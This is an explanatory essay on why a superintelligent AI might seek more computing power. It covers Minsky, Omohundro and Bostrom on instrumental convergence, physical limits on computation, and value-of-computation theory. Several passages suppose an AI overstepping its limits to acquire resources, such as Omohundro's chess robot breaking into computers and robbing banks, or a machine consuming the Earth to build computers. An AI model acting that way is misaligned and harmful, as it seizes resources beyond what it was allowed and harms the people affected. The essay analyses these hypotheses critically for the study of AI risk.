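# Why a superintelligent system would want more computing power

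## The claim and where it comes from

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one or can say what goals it would have. But since about 1990, several researchers have argued that it would, fairly predictably, have a reason to get more computing power, because more would probably help it achieve whatever goal it had.

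The argument is that better decisions help with almost any goal, and that more computing power can improve decisions. A system that chooses actions by their effect on its goal therefore has a reason to acquire computing power, even if the goal has nothing to do with computers and nobody programmed the system to want them. The first claim is hard to dispute. Most of the difficulty is in the second, because extra computing power sometimes improves a decision a great deal and sometimes hardly at all, and acquiring the hardware always takes resources.

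Computing power, or compute, is the number of operations a system can carry out, per second or in total. An operation is one elementary step of arithmetic or logic, such as multiplying two numbers. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. Training compute is what developers use to make an AI model, by adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on many examples. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task, and a model that reasons for an hour uses far more of it than one that answers at once. A system that acquired extra hardware could use it to train a better successor or to think longer about its current problem.

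A thing has instrumental value when it is worth having as a means to some further goal, as money is for most people. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In this literature, a machine "wants" computing power if computing power has instrumental value for its final goal and the machine acts accordingly, whether or not it feels any desire.

### From Minsky's example to a general thesis

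The best-known illustration comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He imagined a machine given the job of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The machine might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently, according to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which retells the speculation from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In other versions the machine consumes the whole solar system, and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits Minsky only as the possible origin.

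The example is well chosen because a proof takes up no land and threatens nobody, so the goal looks harmless. But it may favor the claim too much, because finding a proof is almost pure computation, which makes hardware the obvious thing to run short of. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared, gives two conditions for extending the example to other goals. More computing power must improve the pursuit of the goal, and building the computers must not use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better elsewhere. A mathematical goal meets both conditions almost automatically, but a goal that needs steel, land or human goodwill may not.

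It is hard to say exactly when Minsky had the idea. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes a 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which Minsky warned against designing goal-achieving programs that make themselves ever more powerful, but the passage doesn't mention hardware. In 2015, Eric Drexler wrote down a closer match from a conversation in about 1990, when he was Minsky's doctoral student. Minsky remarked that learning a language is, for an infant, a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. A recollection written down 25 years later is not strong evidence for the wording, but it contains the whole idea, including the part people find odd, that the subgoal can be vastly bigger than the goal.

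Steve Omohundro, who ran an AI company called Self-Aware Systems, gave a general argument for why machines would behave this way, not just the one in the anecdote. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems would converge on one kind of design, whatever design they began with, and would tend towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity.

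The argument starts with the waste that inconsistent preferences cause. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives in a circle, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove every source of such waste. Omohundro then appeals to a theorem from economics that an agent without this kind of waste must behave as if it maximised expected utility. This means acting as if it gave each possible outcome a number for its desirability (its utility), weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and took the action with the highest total.

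Everything a system does, whether computational or physical, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Having more of these resources helps with almost any goal, so a system that maximises expected utility will tend to acquire them unless its goals give it a reason not to. Computing power is not one of Omohundro's four resources, but a system uses them to make computers.

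*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The claim is therefore about what systems do by default. If a designer writes a goal that penalises taking over other people's machines, the argument no longer predicts that the system will take them over.

The drives most relevant to computing power are efficiency and acquisition, which partly compete. A system that is short of computation can look for more hardware, or it can get more out of the hardware it has by improving its algorithms or compressing its data. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk from the previous year, explains that the second option is attractive because a better algorithm improves performance for the whole of the system's future. Omohundro also proposed the resource balance principle.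 When a system has divided its resources well, the last unit given to each part adds the same amount to expected utility. If it doesn't, the system gains by moving resources to the part where they add more. The principle tells a designer how to split hardware between memory and processing, and Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies it to sense organs as well. People who cite Omohundro on the drive to acquire resources seldom mention that this principle can weigh against acquiring more computing power, since a system with plenty of processors and poor sensors should seek better sensors instead.

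The link to computing power is also most explicit in the 2013 piece. Its example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both. Omohundro reasons from these subgoals to breaking into computers and robbing banks. That last step also requires that the robot expects to get away with it, has no easier lawful way to get the same hardware, and has a goal that gives no weight to the harm. Omohundro stipulates the last condition but does not argue for the other two.

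Four years after *The Basic AI Drives*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea with more qualifications in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system might have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals nevertheless serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without one. For example, filing a tax return serves most of what people want, but they don't have a drive to do it.

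Three of Bostrom's convergent goals bear on computing power. The first is cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements in an agent's own rationality and intelligence. These tend to improve its decisions, which makes it more likely to reach its goals. Bostrom spends most of the discussion on exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence. If knowledge and intelligence take time, effort, storage or processing, an agent might prefer to have less of them. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent that values information only as a means has no use for information that will never affect its decisions. An agent may even have a final goal of staying ignorant of something, or do better in its dealings with others by not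 knowing it.

One of these exceptions concerns a basic premise of Omohundro's argument, that a self-improving system will root out its irrationalities because a clever opponent could exploit them. Omohundro adds that it would do so only where the repair doesn't take too many resources, but Bostrom gives this limit more weight. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a bookmaker who arranges the right set of bets, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little and saves the effort of making its beliefs consistent. So there is no general reason to expect an agent to become perfectly rational, or to acquire the computing power that would require. Bostrom does expect an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in one special situation, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence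 and so to shape the future as it prefers.

Technological perfection, the next of the three, means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs that the agent values. For software, this could be an algorithm that lets it think faster on the same hardware. For an agent that builds things, it could be engineering that produces a wider range of structures with less energy and cheaper materials. Here too Bostrom weighs the benefits against the drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use a technology and fitting it in with those already in use. Even an agent with no serious rivals might leave a technology alone if it foresaw no use for it, or if developing it would take more resources than the benefits justified.

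In discussing resource acquisition, Bostrom specifically mentions computing power, which could run a superintelligence faster and for longer. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from outside it to build computers that calculate better ways of using the resources inside. Bostrom also argues that an agent might keep acquiring resources even when each addition brings very little benefit, because each addition would also be easier to obtain than the last.

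Critics of the argument have mostly disputed how a superintelligent system would get resources and whom it would hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several of these critics. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall expected powerful systems to behave ethically, since cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that such systems would leave humanity alone. These objections are all compatible with the claim that a superintelligent system would have a use for more computers.

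Both sides have given much less attention to the step from computing power to better decisions. Omohundro and Bostrom mostly take it for granted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model in which resources are whatever makes further actions available, and having more of them can never hurt because the agent is free to leave them unused. An agent in this model therefore has no reason to turn down free resources. The model doesn't show how much a second data centre adds to the first, which depends on what the extra operations would do.

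### Four uses for extra computing

Suppose people ask a capable AI system to protect a river valley from floods. It has maps, rain gauges, pumps, crews, and some computing power. If someone doubled its computing power, or multiplied it by a thousand, the system could use the increase in four ways.

With more computing power, the system could use a finer model of the river. A crude model might treat the valley as a few large basins that fill and drain, while a finer one could include soil wetness, upstream snow, bridge piers and the culverts that tend to block. The system could also simulate more storms, varying where and how fast the rain falls, and count how often the river overflows its banks. Once a storm arrives, it has to direct crews and pumps, and the number of possible plans grows quickly. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten pumps to ten sites, and about 2.4 × 10^18 ways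 to assign twenty pumps to twenty sites. Between floods, it could design a new barrier material by calculating the properties of many candidates, so that a laboratory would only have to make and test the best few.

The first two uses both involve a computer model of a flood, but modelling here means how much detail goes into a single run, while simulation means how many runs there are. Both draw on the same supply of computing power, because the total computation is the amount needed for one run multiplied by the number of runs. If the detailed model needs a hundred times as much computation per run as the crude one, the system can put 10,000 storms through the crude model or 100 through the detailed model with the same total computation.

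If the crude model leaves out a weak stretch of embankment, all 10,000 runs leave it out, and more runs won't fix the omission. The detailed model includes the embankment but is run on only 100 storms. If one storm in 200 is of the dangerous kind, there is about a 61 per cent chance that 100 independently drawn storms include none, whereas 10,000 storms would include about fifty. The better choice depends on whether the system is more uncertain about the valley or about the weather.

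Bostrom's exceptions apply in the valley too. If the authorities will evacuate the lower town tonight regardless of the forecast, a better forecast won't change that decision. If the valley has two pumps and needs twenty, even the best plan for two pumps may leave the town under water, and the system would do better to spend its next pound on a pump.

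## How computing power differs from other resources

A pump bought for the river valley moves water directly, but computing power helps only through several steps. Matter, energy and time go into making hardware, which then uses electricity to perform operations. With a suitable program and good data, those operations lead to better choices, but carrying out the choices still takes pumps, crews and sandbags. If the crews can't reach the river, a better plan for them is useless, no matter how much computing went into it.

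Counting operations gives only a rough idea of what a computer contributes, because chips also differ in how much memory they have and how fast they move data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the capacity of AI chips to run agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

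### Computing power beside fuel, steel, money and land

Computing power helps an agent choose better actions, while most other resources are used to carry them out. In flood control, for example, diesel drives the pumps, steel holds back the water, and low-lying land gives the water somewhere to go. A computer does none of this, but it can help plan how to use the pumps. If a poor plan wastes a third of their capacity, a perfect plan gains as much as buying 50% more pumps. Money is the closest comparison, since it also does nothing until its owner exchanges it for something else. However, money can buy the first pump, while a plan is useful only if there are already pumps to direct.

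Computing power can't be saved for later the way fuel, steel and money can. If a machine stands idle for a day, its owner still has the hardware but can't recover that day's operations. Land is similar, because a farmer who plants nothing this year keeps the field but loses the harvest. A computer's owner can partly make up for this by storing results, for example by simulating storms during the dry season, but only for questions someone thought of in advance.

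Once an agent owns the hardware, each extra calculation costs little more than the electricity it uses, so the agent has a reason to keep the hardware busy even with calculations of very little value. A data centre running at full capacity is therefore poor evidence that its owner needs a second one.

Computing power also moves between tasks almost at once. A processor can simulate a river, then choose a chess move as soon as it has loaded another program. Moving a pump to another site takes a lorry and several hours, steel in a bridge stays there, and land can't be moved. Money moves as fast, but spending it on one thing leaves less for the next. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could also serve almost any goal, so the advantage of computing may lie more in how fast it changes tasks than in how many it can serve. Not all computing power moves so easily, because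 some chips do only one kind of arithmetic well, and a task may need data stored on another continent.

### Better algorithms in place of hardware

Lifting a tonne of water ten metres takes at least about 98,000 joules, whatever method is used. Most computing tasks have no such fixed requirement, because a better method can reach the same answer in far fewer operations.

There are about 5.8 × 10^120 ways to assign 81 pumps to 81 sites. According to *Computational capacity of the universe*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, all the matter in the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations since the universe began, so a computer as large and as old as the universe could not have checked every plan. Yet if the benefit of putting a pump at one site doesn't depend on where the others go, a textbook algorithm can find the best plan in about half a million steps, and the number of steps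 grows roughly as the cube of the number of pumps. When the pumps affect one another, as on a real river, no known method is both fast and certain to find the best plan.

AI developers have also found savings of this kind, though smaller ones. The usual measure is the factor by which the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year. Researchers can also measure how much more capability the same amount of compute produces. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both measures.

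Each year, progress reduces the hardware needed for a fixed level of capability, but estimates of the factor vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, from a study published in 2024, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found that their error bars ran from 1.1 to 300. Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Over five years, a yearly factor of 3 would reduce the hardware needed about 240-fold, and a factor of 10 would reduce it 100,000-fold.

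The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little compute later models needed to match a capability that others had already reached. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds training data and model size fixed and finds a factor of only about 1.6. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the measured gain, which would help explain Gundlach's low figure. The estimates also rest on limited data, since developers often don't publish how much compute they used. For running finished models, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

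Better algorithms can replace computing power, as all these figures suggest, but some are also worth much more when there is a lot of hardware to run them on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000.

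On this extrapolation, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88 per cent of the total gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so most of the effect lies well beyond anything the researchers tested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that, if the effect is real, developers would have gained much less from their new algorithms if they had not also been adding hardware.

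A better algorithm can raise or lower an agent's demand for hardware. An agent with one fixed task needs fewer machines, but an agent that always has more to work out may want more of them, because each one now achieves more. AI companies have acted like the second agent: training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year while efficiency improved. But these companies compete with each other, and an agent without rivals might have less reason to do the same.

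### The limit set by what is left to decide

Suppose the current plan for the valley would save 870 of 1,000 threatened homes, and the best possible plan with the same pumps and crews would save 900. More computing power could then save at most 30 more homes. More pumps could save the other 100. They would also give the system more decisions to make, so buying them could make computing power more valuable again.

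Bostrom's exception for information that never affects a decision rests on the same reasoning. In formal models, the value of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it. The difference is zero if the information doesn't change the decision.

This cap is tighter when the agent has less time. Tonight, the system can only move the pumps it has. Over ten years, it could also raise money, persuade people to build elsewhere, or design a better barrier, and the best of these plans might save every home. So the cap should restrain an agent with a small, urgent task much more than one with a distant goal and many ways to reach it.

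### Computing as an end in itself

For some goals, the computation is itself what the agent wants. Bostrom lists running simulated lives and civilisations among the uses for extra computing power. An agent's final goal might be for as many happy digital minds as possible to exist, where a digital mind is one that runs as a program. Philosophers dispute whether a program could have experiences, but an agent could have this goal either way.

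The cap from the flood example does not apply to this agent, because a second data centre can hold as many minds as the first, even if the agent has no decisions left to improve. If an algorithm halves the operations each mind needs, the agent can run twice as many minds and still has a use for every machine. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that for goals of this sort the value produced always rises with resources, and may rise more than proportionally.

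An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible is an in-between case. It wants computation only as a means to the digits, but it uses computers to calculate them as well as to help choose how, and there is always another digit to calculate. Like Minsky's proof-searching machine, this agent is an unusually easy case. For most goals, the reason to acquire computing power has to be that it improves the agent's decisions.

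### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

Physics limits how much computing an agent can do, for any purpose, with a given amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. This is because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. If a machine resets a bit to 0 when it could have been either 0 or 1, the information about its earlier value must be preserved elsewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules.

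The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room. One watt can therefore power at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second.

Computers use far more energy than the minimum needed to erase a bit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap at a factor of a billion, but the works it cites for that figure are more than ten years old. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second on 700 watts. That is 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or about 240 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. But a single sixteen-bit multiplication takes at least hundreds of logic steps, many of which discard information, so the room for improvement is smaller than this ratio.

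People disagree about how much the thermodynamic limit on computing would restrain a superintelligent system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, estimated that the human brain falls short of this limit by a factor of about half a million, which would leave machines plenty of room to be more efficient. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), objects that a synapse's operation is closer to a multiplication than to the flip of a switch, so it needs far more energy, and that the wiring needs more still. On this view, the brain is already about as efficient as conventional hardware can be.

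Commenters replied that an AI could be bigger, with a brain the size of a factory and a power station to run it. This seems right about acquisition, because a system that can't get more operations out of each joule needs more energy to do more computing.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasure. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be worked out from its output, and it doesn't have to release any heat. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three pairs of inputs.

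The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping the inputs. It takes three bits, passes two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. The gate can run backwards to recover all three original bits.

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation could work reversibly. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until its working memory returns to its starting state. This takes extra memory and steps, and the machine has to run slowly because running faster wastes more energy per step. It still has to erase some data, because it needs blank memory to write on and has to clear away the errors it corrects. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that real machines will always have some overhead of this kind.

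### How much a kilogram could compute

Energy limits speed as well, even in a computer that erases nothing. A physical system with energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to a clearly different one. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) shows that it can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each one runs proportionately slower.

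Nobody is likely to build this computer, because it would have to convert all of its matter into energy. Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the limit for the extreme computer by a factor of a thousand for parallel work, in which many steps run at once, and by a factor of a billion for serial work, in which each step waits for the last. It lowers the estimate for ordinary matter only to about 10^39.

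Even that lower figure is more than people could get by covering the Earth's surface with today's chips. The physical limits therefore leave a lot of room to improve hardware as well as to acquire more of it. A system that knew how to build computers close to those limits might need surprisingly little matter.

### Waste heat and signal delay

A computer that runs close to its limits has to get rid of a lot of heat. Lloyd's one-kilogram machine could send its errors away only through its surface, as radiation. Even with one error in every 10^10 operations, 4 × 10^26 watts would flow through it, about as much as the Sun gives off.

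Heat is a problem for less extreme machines too, because a large computer has less surface per unit of volume than a small one of the same shape. Sandberg and colleagues consider a sphere in very cold space that cools only by radiation. The heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so using energy ten times as fast makes it about 1.8 times as hot. By Landauer's limit, each erasure then takes 1.8 times as much energy, so the sphere can do only 5.6 times as many erasures per second. An agent with a fixed stock of energy would get more erasures out of it by using it slowly.

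Distance makes it harder to use scattered hardware as one machine. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. In that time, a chip performing 10^15 operations a second completes about 4 × 10^13. If each step of a calculation needs an answer from the other side of the planet, the calculation can take only about a dozen steps a second, however fast the processors are.

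For a civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies, Sandberg and colleagues put the communication delay at 326 million years. This delay matters much less for work that splits into independent parts and for goals that an agent can satisfy locally, such as running happy minds. For other work, distant hardware may be worth much less than the same hardware nearby.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

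Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is getting colder. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilisation wanting as much computation as possible should gather resources early and then wait. They offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. Perhaps the oldest civilisations are dormant while the universe cools, like animals that aestivate, or sleep through a hot summer.

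The argument for a civilisation delaying its computation starts from the erasures that even reversible computers need. Each erasure takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature. The argument uses the temperature of the coldest natural surroundings, because cooling a machine below that takes work. Those surroundings are now the cosmic background radiation, at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, the temperature should fall to a floor of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough for roughly 10^30 times as many erasures as it is now. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, would allow more computation than the whole observable universe would today. Without the floor, waiting longer would always allow more computation, so the civilisation would never start.

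A real civilisation would gain less, because its own heat would keep it above the minimum temperature. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation that used up the ordinary matter of a supercluster in 10^33 years could perform about 10^80 bit erasures. A much slower one, running at 10^-8 kelvin on about as much power as a large power station produces, could perform 10^93.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that this counts the wrong resource. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. Erasing a random bit moves one bit of entropy elsewhere, so the civilisation needs matter with room for it. That room, called negentropy, is the difference between the matter's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error,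 whatever the temperature of the sky.

For example, an ideal engine running between two blocks of metal at different temperatures can power a machine that moves the entropy of errors into the colder block until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of errors the machine can erase depends only on how much more entropy the blocks can take in, so waiting for the background radiation to cool would not increase it.

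The original argument works only if the civilisation has to send its entropy into the background radiation. That might be true in the distant future, once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within that matter. Even a block at a uniform temperature would then yield more erasures as the sky became colder. But today's universe is full of hot stars and cold dust, so the reply seems right on this point. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model omits features of an expanding universe, such as the falling density of the radiation, that could undermine both arguments.

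Both sides expect a civilisation that wants unlimited computation to take control of a great deal of matter early on. The reply adds a reason to take even seemingly useless matter. A civilisation could make it into a container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and have a new place to put entropy as the sky outside cooled.

Bennett and colleagues point out that computing is not the only reason to collect negentropy. A civilisation that wanted to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art would have the same reason to collect it, because friction uses up negentropy just as correcting errors does.

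## What one more computation is worth

For most agents, the value of computing power depends on how much the next calculation would improve a decision. Researchers have been working on how to measure this since the 1960s. They define the value of computation as the expected improvement in a decision from one more calculation, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses.

### The formula and the stopping rule

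In ordinary decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, regardless of the effort needed to find it. The statistician I. J. Good called this type I rationality. An agent with type II rationality also considers the time and effort spent deliberating, as a chess player must when the clock is running. In 1968 Good proposed using this idea to control how a chess program searches for a move. James Matheson reached a similar idea that year, starting from Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2012).

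In the late 1980s, two groups built the idea into programs. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied it to emergency medicine, and Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied it to the board game Othello. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is:

value(c) = E[worth of the best action after c] − worth of the best action now − cost(c)

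An action's value is its expected utility, given the agent's current beliefs. A computation's value is an average over the results it might have, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. At each step, the agent runs the computation with the highest value. When no available computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

### A choice between two plans

Suppose the system protecting the river valley has to choose between two plans. Plan A repairs the old embankment and is worth 10 for certain. Plan B sends the water through a set of culverts. It is worth 13 if the culverts can carry the flow and 5 if they can't, and the system thinks these are equally likely. The system has the engineering drawings, so it could find out whether the culverts can carry the flow by doing a long calculation.

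Plan B is worth 9 on average, so without the calculation the system picks plan A and gets 10. If it does the calculation, half the time it finds that plan B is worth 13 and switches, and the other half it keeps plan A. The average of 13 and 10 is 11.5, so the calculation is worth 1.5 minus the value of the resources it uses.

All of that gain comes from the cases where the calculation makes the system switch plans. If plan B were worth either 4 or 6, the system would be just as unsure about the culverts, but the calculation would be worth nothing because plan A would be better either way.

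The calculation gives the system no new facts about the valley. The drawings already determine whether the culverts are big enough, but the system hasn't worked it out yet. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) calls the result of thinking internal information, in contrast to the external information that Howard studied. An ideal reasoner that saw every consequence of its data at once would gain nothing from computing, though it could still gain from a new rain gauge. For a real agent, the mathematics is much the same for computing and for gathering data. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, use one model for both, in which the agent uses some resource and gets a result that shifts its estimates.

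However, more computing can't extract information that the data don't contain. Suppose the drawings are old, and even a complete analysis would leave the system only 80 per cent sure that the culverts are big enough. After a favourable result, plan B is worth 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.4. The average outcome is then 10.7, so the analysis is worth at most 0.7, however much hardware the system has. An engineer who measured the culverts could add another 0.8.

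### Thinking while the patient waits

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman studied a case in which the main drawback of more computation is delay. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Using one unnecessarily would expose her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, but her heart may stop if she needs one and doesn't get it. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

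The program gets this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. Calculating it exactly is slow, but the program can find an upper and a lower bound and keep narrowing the gap between them. On a computer of the time, the gap halved about every 36 seconds, so after 72 seconds it was about 0.25. Suppose the bounds are then 0.5 and 0.75, and the threshold is 0.4. Both bounds are above the threshold, so the exact probability can't change the treatment and the program should stop. Horvitz and colleagues found that the threshold could fall outside the bounds well before the calculation finished.

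Delay can also cancel the entire benefit of further computation. In the same model, treating respiratory failure becomes less useful the longer the program waits, until it is no better than not treating it at all, so a rough answer before that point is worth more than a perfect one after it.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) works out the best time to stop thinking for some simple patterns of improvement. In one of them, an answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds of thinking, so its value rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. If each second of delay subtracts c from that value, the agent should stop after ln(k/c)/k seconds, when more thinking would add value only as fast as the delay removes it. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds. Doubling c reduces it to 2.23 seconds, and if c reaches 0.1 the agent should act without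 thinking at all.

### Multiplying the stakes by a million

Now suppose that everything in the flood example is worth a million times as much. Plan A is worth 10 million, and plan B is worth 5 million or 13 million. Finding out plan B's value is now worth 1.5 million minus the cost of the calculation. A calculation that costs 2 would have been a waste before, but now it gains the system 1,499,998. But if plan B is worth 4 million or 6 million, the calculation is still worth nothing, because the system will choose plan A either way.

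Higher stakes affect the decision about whether to think only if the loss from thinking stays the same. If an hour of thinking lets in floodwater that destroys a tenth of whatever the valley contains, multiplying the stakes by a million also multiplies that loss by a million, and the best decision doesn't change.

Hay and colleagues prove that, in general, the average number of computations an agent should perform is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the original example, perfect information is worth 1.5, so if each computation costs 0.001, the limit is 1,500. If the stakes are a million times higher, the limit is 1.5 billion. An individual run can exceed the limit when the evidence keeps cancelling out. Each time it does, the agent is back where it started and has as good a reason to continue as before, since the cost of its earlier computations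 can't be recovered.

The best amount of thinking may be far below this upper limit. If a single calculation settles the question, the agent needs only one, whatever the stakes. If the answer improves gradually, the best amount depends on the pattern of improvement. In the example with k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, multiplying the stakes by a million increases the best thinking time from about 9 seconds to about 147, only 16 times as long. Horvitz and Breese also consider a slower pattern, in which the remaining error falls as a power of the time spent. If the error is inversely proportional to time, a million times the stakes justifies 1,000 times as much thinking. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of time, it justifies 10,000 times as much.

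A very important goal gives an agent a reason to think for longer, but the measured returns determine whether that means a little more computing or a vast amount.

A computation is also worth more when an agent can use its result many times. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) distinguishes computation that improves one output of a fixed model from a resource-intensive step that lets a learner consider new kinds of explanation. The benefits of the second kind extend over all the remaining decisions. If the culvert calculation would improve a thousand similar choices by 1.5 each, it would be worth 1,500 before subtracting the resources used, but an agent that looked only at the first choice would value it at 1.5.

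### Deciding what to think about

To follow the stopping rule exactly, an agent would have to know the value of every calculation it could do next, including how each would combine with later ones. Working this out is itself a calculation, and is often harder than solving the original problem. Researchers call this kind of reasoning about reasoning "metareasoning".

Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper with delivery trucks in three cities. A program can find better routes for each city, and the company knows exactly how much it would save for any number of hours the program spends on each. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole plan because the program has to work on the third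 city for a long time before it finds a large saving.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that problems of this kind are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The newspaper's problem is hard even though the company can predict the results perfectly. It becomes easy if the returns in every city diminish from the start, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they need a set-up phase before they improve anything. Some versions of the problem are harder still when an agent is also unsure what results its calculations will produce.

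For this reason, Sezener argues that an agent with perfect metareasoning would often do worse than one with none, because it would reach the same decisions using far more computing. A limited amount of metareasoning usually works better than either, so researchers have looked for approximations that need little computing.

The simplest approximation is to treat the next computation as if it were the last. This works well when each computation helps less than the one before, but otherwise it can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the flood system has only rough calculations, each of which independently gives the right answer about the culverts 60 per cent of the time. One favourable result raises the expected worth of plan B to 9.8, which is still below 10, so a single calculation can't change the choice and has no value under this approximation. But two favourable results raise plan B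 to about 10.5, and doing both calculations is worth 0.14. If each calculation uses resources worth 0.05, the system should do both, but under this approximation it would never start.

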